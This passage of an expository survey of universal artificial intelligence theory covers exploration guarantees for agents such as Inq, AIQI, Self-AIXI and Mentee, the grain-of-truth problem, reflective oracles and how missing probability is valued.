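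These probabilities are enough for the theorem because they are positive. If the best $m$-step expedition offered a substantial information gain infinitely often, Inq would complete such expeditions infinitely often and gain infinite information, which is impossible because the prior has finite entropy. The gain from every expedition therefore tends to zero. When an expedition is expected to yield no information, the mixture already predicts its outcome correctly, so the mixture's predictions for every $m$-step plan converge to $\mu$'s. Inq's probability of exploring also tends to zero, and its remaining actions maximise a value that is now nearly correct.

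The proof assumes that $\mu$ has positive weight and that the effective horizon is bounded. For the class of all computable environments, Cohen, Catt and Hutter use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+c)K(\nu)}$ with a small $c>0$, which gives the prior finite entropy. If the horizon grows, correct predictions for every fixed $m$ may not be enough. They tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard in this class.

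The proof also bounds how long Inq keeps exploring. For one-step expeditions, the expected sum of $p_1^2$ over all time is at most $\eta$ times the entropy, divided by $w(\mu)$. The entropy limits the average over all hypotheses, and dividing by the weight of the true hypothesis gives a limit for $\mu$ itself. This limit is again exponential in $K(\mu)$. With $\eta=1$, an entropy of 10 and $w(\mu)=2^{-20}$, $p_1$ could exceed 0.01 on up to about 100 billion steps.

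Cohen, Catt and Hutter compared approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. One cell contained a dispenser that gave an agent entering it a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents planned only six steps ahead and estimated the value of a plan from 600 simulated futures per decision. They averaged the results over 50 runs with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=1$. All three agents performed about equally well on the small grid, but Inq and BayesExp, still about equal to each other, beat Thompson sampling on the large one.

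The paper suggests that when Thompson sampling draws a grid whose dispenser is more than six steps away, it finds no reward to plan for and wanders at random. This happens because the agent plans only a short distance ahead, so the result is weak evidence about the ideal agent. Exploring a grid also only requires visiting new cells, and there were no traps. The experiment shows that information gain can guide exploration in a small class of hypotheses, but it doesn't test the theorem.

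### Learning returns instead of environments

AIXI and the other agents described above plan using hypotheses about the environment. Many practical reinforcement learning agents instead estimate directly how much reward each action will bring. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define an agent of this type, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), and prove that it is nearly optimal in general environments.

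For each possible next action, AIQI predicts its own return, meaning the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. With probability $1-\tau$, it takes the action with the highest expected return, and otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. It makes these predictions using Bayesian mixtures whose hypotheses are rules for predicting returns.

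The agent doesn't know a return until $H$ steps later, so an ordinary sequence predictor would be missing the most recent returns. AIQI therefore uses $N\ge H$ predictors in rotation. Each predictor uses a copy of the history that includes the return only at every $N$th step, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. By the predictor's next turn, the agent knows all the earlier returns in that copy.

The theorem states that, for suitable parameters, the gap $V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is eventually at most $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Kim and Lee's conditions allow a return horizon of $H=917$ steps, $N=1{,}307$ predictors, $M=10{,}000$ levels and one random choice in 10,000 steps. Their main assumption, called a grain of truth, is that each mixture includes the true distribution of AIQI's returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's own future choices,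 and therefore on the mixtures themselves. A known construction meets this condition.

The proof begins with a more modest kind of optimality. Let $\delta_1$ be the amount by which the agent's value would rise if it took the best action now and then went back to its usual policy. Accurate return predictions keep $\delta_1$ small, because AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest predicted return. Applying the same comparison at one step after another gives

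$$V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}\;\le\;\gamma^{L}+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{l}\,\mathbb E\big[\delta_1(h_{<t+l})\big]$$

where $L=N-H+1$ and the average runs over futures in which the agent departs from its policy for up to $L$ steps. With the parameters above, $L$ is 391 and $\gamma^{L}$ is about 0.02.

These futures are largely off-policy, so predictions about them could be wrong. Random exploration solves this by giving every series of actions a nonzero probability. With two possible actions, a particular series of 391 actions has a probability of at least $10^{-1682}$. On-policy convergence therefore extends to that series in the limit, though the proof gives no reason to expect this within a realistic time.

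This argument needs a constant rate of exploration. If an agent explored with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it would miss an action that matters only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the expected number of explorations at those steps is only $1/2+1/4+1/8+\ldots=1$. With a constant rate, the agent explores at infinitely many of those steps. But this means AIQI never stops making random choices, which is one reason its gap need not vanish. With the parameters above, these choices would lower its value by only about 0.01, even if each one made all later reward impossible.

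AIQI is not guaranteed to be self-optimising. If it takes over from another policy, it learns the returns that actions had under that policy, and these can be misleading. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, each episode lasts $H$ steps and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent takes action 1 at every step. Any other first action leads to a small reward, such as 0.3, while starting with action 1 and then deviating gives nothing. If the old policy completes the series only 15 per cent of the time after starting it, action 1 has an average reward of 0.15, so AIQI avoids it. An agent that learned the environment would find the full series and repeat it.

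The same technique repairs an earlier proof. In 2023, Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts both the environment and its own future actions. Instead of planning, it takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will then behave as predicted. Their proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal relied on a condition called off-policy sensibility, which Cole Wyeth and later Kim and Lee considered unjustified.

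Kim and Lee add random exploration at a constant rate and prove that the gap of this modified Self-AIXI is eventually at most some $\varepsilon$ that depends on the rate. Convergence over hypothetical futures replaces the old condition, but the agent's class of policies must still include its own policy. The result does not cover the original Self-AIXI, which has no random exploration. If that agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, it is deterministic and cannot achieve strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments.

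| Agent | What leads it to explore | Class and main conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | higher expected reward in $\xi$ | all computable environments | neither strong nor weak asymptotic optimality |
| Optimistic agent | the best surviving hypothesis | $N$ deterministic environments, geometric discounting | exactly optimal from some step on |
| Optimistic agent with threshold $z$ | the best surviving hypothesis | $N$ environments that may involve chance, geometric discounting | gap eventually below any $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-z(N-1)$ |
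| Thompson sampling | a random draw from the current weights | any countable class | expected gap tends to zero |
| BayesExp | expected information gain above a falling threshold | all computable environments, prior of finite entropy | weak asymptotic optimality |
| Inq | random choice, more likely if there is more to learn | any countable class, prior of finite entropy, bounded horizon | strong asymptotic optimality |
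| AIQI | random choice at a constant rate | grain of truth for its returns, geometric or faster discounting | gap eventually at most $\varepsilon$ |
| Self-AIXI with random exploration | random choice at a constant rate | countable class, grain of truth for its own policy | gap eventually at most $\varepsilon$ |

### Trying everything

In the earlier example, a Bayesian agent never pulled an unknown arm because it might be a trap. An optimistic agent with the same three hypotheses pulls the arm immediately, even if it has good reason to think a trap is likely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a similar result for every agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

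Their theorem concerns any event $E$ that the agent could bring about. The event is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps $k$, a probability $\varepsilon>0$ and a type of situation that a program can recognise, such that

- the situation occurs infinitely often
- following the policy for $k$ steps from any such situation would make $E$ happen with a probability above $\varepsilon$.

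The theorem also assumes that there is no heaven. This means that, with probability 1, the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1 again and again:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1$$

Under this assumption, if $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, then with probability 1 the event $E$ either happens or stops being accessible. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a slightly weaker version, in which the situation must occur in a positive fraction of all steps.

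Suppose a robot passes the edge of a cliff every day, and $E$ is the robot's destruction. Driving over the edge is a simple policy. If the robot did so only finitely often, or never, its history would be compatible with another computable environment, in which driving over the edge one more time leads to a reward of 1 forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot's value must approach the optimal value in that environment too. The optimal value at the edge there is 1, but the value of a robot that never drove over the edge again would stay below 1 by a fixed amount. The robot must therefore keep driving over the edge for as long as it keeps reaching it. If each attempt destroys it with a probability of 1 per cent, it survives 459 attempts with a probability of about 1 per cent.

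The assumption that there is no heaven matters because a robot whose value already approached 1 would gain nothing from the cliff. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything in this sense even if the assumption fails, according to the paper.

Destruction can also become inaccessible, for example if the robot loses its wheels or someone puts up a fence. The paper calls an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, on the grounds that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before this happened. That is a judgement about the real world, not part of the theorem. The paper concedes that destruction, under a particular definition, could become inaccessible for irrelevant reasons, such as a fence around one cliff, and it leaves the definition open. The theorem also sets no time limit for the agent to be destroyed or incapacitated.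 Inq's long expeditions are so improbable that this could take longer than any lifetime of interest.

With random exploration at a constant rate, the danger can come much sooner. Suppose AIQI has two actions, one of which is always fatal. Even if AIQI has learned to avoid the fatal action, with the parameters above it will take it by chance after 20,000 steps on average. AIQI meets its guarantee while it is alive, because so small a risk barely lowers its discounted value. It also meets the guarantee after it dies, as any agent in a trap does.

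### Whether asymptotic optimality is desirable

An agent in a trap counts as asymptotically optimal, so *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* warns that asymptotic optimality does not guarantee a useful agent. The results on destruction make the problem worse, because they show that in dangerous environments, pursuing asymptotic optimality leads the agent into a trap.

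In recoverable environments, the same standard is valuable because it implies sublinear regret under suitable discounting. It is also less demanding if the designer can exclude some environments. The proof about the cliff relies on the hypothesis that driving over the edge leads to heaven, so an agent whose class excludes that hypothesis does not have to test it. But the designer must then already know which hypotheses are safe to exclude.

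AIXI's refusal to explore therefore looks more reasonable. The example with the unknown change comes from a passage where Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that it can be sensible to stop exploring when the risk outweighs the benefit. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something. Asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump. This doesn't make AIXI safe, however, since it takes any risk that looks worthwhile under its prior.

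### Exploring with a mentor

As an alternative, Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor can be a human or another program, and need not be close to optimal. Mentee keeps weights over environments and over policies the mentor might be following. It sometimes lets the mentor choose the next action. The probability of doing so depends, much as in Inq, on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy by following the mentor for $m$ steps. Otherwise, it takes AIXI's action.

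If the effective horizon is bounded, both priors have finite entropy, and the classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$, then the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero, and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\ge0$$

with probability 1, where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy. Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The proof is nearly the one for Inq, with the mentor's policy in place of the most informative expeditions. Mentee learns what that policy leads to, so it can't go on underestimating it.

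Kosoy's agent, which also relies on an advisor, has a bound on its total regret, but only in environments with finitely many states. Mentee's guarantee covers all computable environments but is weaker. It also has the same gap as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee's value with the mentor's starting from Mentee's own history. If Mentee enters a trap while acting on its own beliefs, the mentor could do no better from there, so the guarantee still holds. The paper introducing Mentee acknowledges that only the agent's exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is safe.

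The experiments with Mentee used 10 by 10 grids with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent fell in. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap and the same probability of containing a dispenser, and the dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, and it asked for help on about 7 per cent of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. Only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were, so the comparison shows the value of that knowledge rather than of a better way to explore alone.

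Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this arrangement to childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of irreversible harm, so that the child could break an arm but not a neck. The strongest guarantee they found for an agent that doesn't eventually try everything is that it matches a mentor in all computable environments.

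## When the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses

The convergence theorems for AIXI, and for agents that explore more than AIXI, assume that the true environment $\mu$ is among the agent's hypotheses. For a Bayesian agent, this means that the mixture gives $\mu$ a positive weight $w(\mu)$. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied learning in repeated games, called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. Without it, the bound of $K(\mu)\ln2$ on the total relative entropy no longer applies. The agent may still predict well, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

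Solomonoff's predictor also needs the true source to be among its hypotheses, but that assumption is easier to accept for prediction. The source doesn't respond to the predictor, so enlarging the class of hypotheses doesn't change the source. An agent's environment, however, may include other agents that are learning about that agent, so enlarging its class of hypotheses could change how they behave.

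In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic, know the rules and try to win every round. If each had learned to predict the other, both would win every round. Only one player can win a round, so at least one must keep predicting wrongly. That player's mixture cannot give the other's policy positive weight, because the player would then have learned to predict it.

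*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing policy to the first player's class doesn't solve the problem. This changes the first player's mixture and therefore its best policy. The second player's class may not contain this new policy, and adding it changes the second player's best policy in turn. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class that already contains the best policies of the agents that use it.

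Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Suppose the game repeats forever and the class contains only policies that cooperate until a fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. After the first defection, every policy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first, so its best policy is always in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property. Against a player who might forgive a defection, the best reply can be to cooperate again, and no policy in the class does so.

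### How far AIXI is from being computable

AIXI's hypothesis class is large, but it doesn't contain AIXI itself. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program computes AIXI's policy, whichever universal machine defines it. The proof resembles Lattimore and Hutter's argument against computable policies. If a program computed AIXI's policy, a computable environment $\mu$ could run that program, give no reward while the agent follows the policy, and give a reward of 1 forever once it departs. AIXI would come to expect almost no reward from following its policy, while departing would always be worth at least $w(\mu)$. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

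AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI and reveals its actions is not computable in general. AIXI's class also includes some incomputable semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, but it doesn't include an incomputable environment of this kind. The environment's probabilities always add up to 1, and any semimeasure with that property is computable if a program can approximate it from below.

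For some incomputable quantities, a program can print rising estimates that converge to the true value. The universal mixture $\xi$ is one of these, since a program can run more and more hypotheses for longer and longer and add up their contributions. A quantity is limit computable if some program's estimates converge to it, even if they rise and fall along the way and nobody can tell when they are close. The probability of the next percept under $\xi$ is limit computable. A program can estimate it by dividing one rising estimate by another, so the result can rise or fall.

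AIXI's policy raises two further difficulties. The first is that a program with good enough estimates will eventually detect any difference in value between two actions, but no finite amount of computation can confirm that their values are equal. A policy that only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value avoids this problem. The second comes from Hutter's definition of value for an infinite horizon, which counts rewards only in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter show that an $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is limit computable if value instead counts every reward the agent receives, even if the interaction later ends.

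| Quantity | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Probability of a percept sequence under $\xi$ | approximate it from below |
| Probability of the next percept under $\xi$ | approximate it in the limit |
| AIXI within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, every reward counts | approximate it in the limit |
| AIXI exactly optimal, every reward counts | Leike and Hutter's bounds leave this open |
| AIXI within a small $\varepsilon$ of optimal, only endless futures count | not even approximate it in the limit, on some universal machines |
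| Policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for a known computable $\mu$ | compute it |

Limit computability is weaker than computability, so settling for an $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI doesn't in general bring the agent into its own class.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve the grain-of-truth problem with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary component that a program can consult. One asks this oracle whether a program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability above $p$. $T$ may use random bits and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

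Letting the oracle answer at random prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is below 1/2, this probability is above 1/2, so the oracle should always answer yes. If $q$ is above 1/2, the oracle should always answer no. Only $q=1/2$ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

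An agent can find a program's output probability as precisely as it likes by asking the oracle about different values of $p$. Ten questions narrow it down to within about a thousandth. If the program might run forever without output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one of the possible outputs. Every program that uses the oracle therefore defines a probability measure, and Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments defined this way. The mixture over the class is also defined by such a program, so it belongs to the class.

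The best policies belong to it too. To choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V^*(\alpha)-V^*(\beta)+1\big)$$

where $V^*(\alpha)$ and $V^*(\beta)$ are the values of taking each action and acting optimally afterwards. It then asks whether this probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may say anything, and either action is optimal. The agent never has to establish that there is a tie, which is what makes exact optimality difficult for AIXI. It follows, as Leike notes, that a Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

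Leike and colleagues construct a limit-computable reflective oracle by search. At stage $k$, the search has provisional answers to the first $k$ questions, each a probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps to look for contradictions. If it finds none, it adds another question. If every extension leads to a contradiction, it goes back and revises earlier answers. Every answer converges because each stage has finitely many options and a consistent oracle exists.

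### Play between agents with a grain of truth

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing its own strategy alone, and an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$. Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players with a grain of truth eventually play almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Their theorem covers repeated games in which every player knows its own payoffs and observes the others' moves.

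Leike and colleagues claimed that their class satisfies the theorem's conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper didn't prove this, and they supply the proof. They construct a single strategy $\zeta$. For any given strategy in the class, $\zeta$ assigns every series of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the given strategy assigns to it. Each player uses $\zeta$ to predict every opponent, and its best reply is also in the class. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future choose each side about half the time, so neither can exploit the other and both can predict correctly.

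This guarantee holds for Bayes-optimal players without any added exploration, but it covers only what happens in actual play, so a player can still be wrong about how an opponent would react to a move the player never makes.

The result also seems to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar showed that no class can combine several desirable properties, one of which roughly requires every randomised strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class. The oracle's class lacks this property. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that small random perturbations of the payoffs prevent convergence, because two actions then almost never have exactly the same value and rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class rules out arbitrary real-valued perturbations, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough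 to make two values exactly equal.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough for them to play well. Leike and colleagues give the example of two agents playing matching pennies who know neither the rules nor that there is an opponent. Both have dogmatic priors, under which departing from a given policy probably leads to zero reward forever. The first agent repeats the pattern $\alpha\alpha\beta$ and the second always plays $\alpha$, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds respectively. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. Each has the true environment in its mixture and learns to predict its own rewards, but neither tries another policy.

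Thompson sampling does better here because it explores. In any computable game, if every player uses it over the oracle's class, the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1. Wyeth and colleagues require weights that add up to exactly 1. The usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ add up to less than 1, so the random draw might select no environment, leaving the agent without a policy to follow.

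These results all assume that the players share one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent can also use an oracle that nothing else in its environment uses, because the class contains every computable environment regardless of which oracle defines the class.

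### Agents that predict themselves

The same construction helps with Self-AIXI, whose convergence proof assumed a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's class contains that policy, but they don't establish the disputed condition of off-policy sensibility.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the boundary between agent and environment. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. An action can then be evidence about the rest of the universe, whereas AIXI's own choices never change the weights of its hypotheses.

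Suppose two copies of an agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both get 2/3 if they cooperate and 1/3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's move as independent gains 1/3 by defecting, whatever the copy does. An agent that expects the copy to make the same choice with probability $q$ compares

$$\tfrac23q\quad\text{for cooperating with}\quad\tfrac13q+(1-q)\quad\text{for defecting}$$

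and cooperates if $q$ is above 3/4.

The paper proves that such agents converge to an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium if they have a grain of truth. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its behaviour relates to that of others. Under additional conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on the true relations between them. To provide the grain of truth, the paper introduces the Reflective Universal Inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles and proves that it exists. This predictor's hypotheses include all computable universes, and it can consistently predict agents that use the same predictor. But the subjective guarantee doesn't bound how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows the truth, since its beliefs may still be wrong about actions it never takes.

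### The value of missing probability

A reflective oracle reassigns the probability that is missing when a program stops producing output, whereas AIXI's mixture leaves it missing. Solomonoff's bound still holds, but an agent must assign some value to the missing part in order to compare the values of its actions.

One interpretation is that the interaction ends, which the literature often describes as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose another, in which the agent simply doesn't know what happens next. A semimeasure $\nu^{\pi}$ then stands for a whole set $C(\nu^{\pi})$ of probability distributions, namely all those that give every event at least the probability that $\nu^{\pi}$ gives it. A cautious agent evaluates a policy by the worst of them:

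$$\min_{P\in C(\nu^{\pi})}\mathbb E_P[u]$$

where $u$ is the utility of the complete history, such as its discounted reward. Theorists use sets of distributions partly to avoid assuming that any single hypothesis is true, so this approach also addresses the lack of a grain of truth. But Wyeth and Hutter don't prove that it leads to good performance when the true environment is missing.

The interpretation can change the agent's choice. In an example adapted from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the other half of the probability is missing. The discount weights are $1/2, 1/4, 1/8,\ldots$

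| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction ends, earlier rewards count | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The interaction ends, only endless futures count | 1/2 | 0 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 0, 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is to receive no reward from then on, which has the same value as the interaction ending. If every possible reward is at least 1/2, even the worst case is fairly good, and action 2 becomes the better choice.

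The zero point of the reward scale also matters. With ordinary probability measures, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But if the interaction can end, the same subtraction gives action 1 a value of −1/2 and action 2 a value of 0, so the agent prefers the action that may end the interaction. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter had already studied such suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

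Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of the history determines the utility almost completely. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an agent that doesn't discount can collect a single reward of $1-1/t$ by acting at step $t$, acting one step later is always better. Wyeth and Hutter also show that a program can approximate the optimal worst-case value from below if the utility is continuous, never negative and itself approximable from below. Approximation from below can fail if missing probability is interpreted as death and rewards can be negative. The worst-case result doesn't directly improve on the limit-computable $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.
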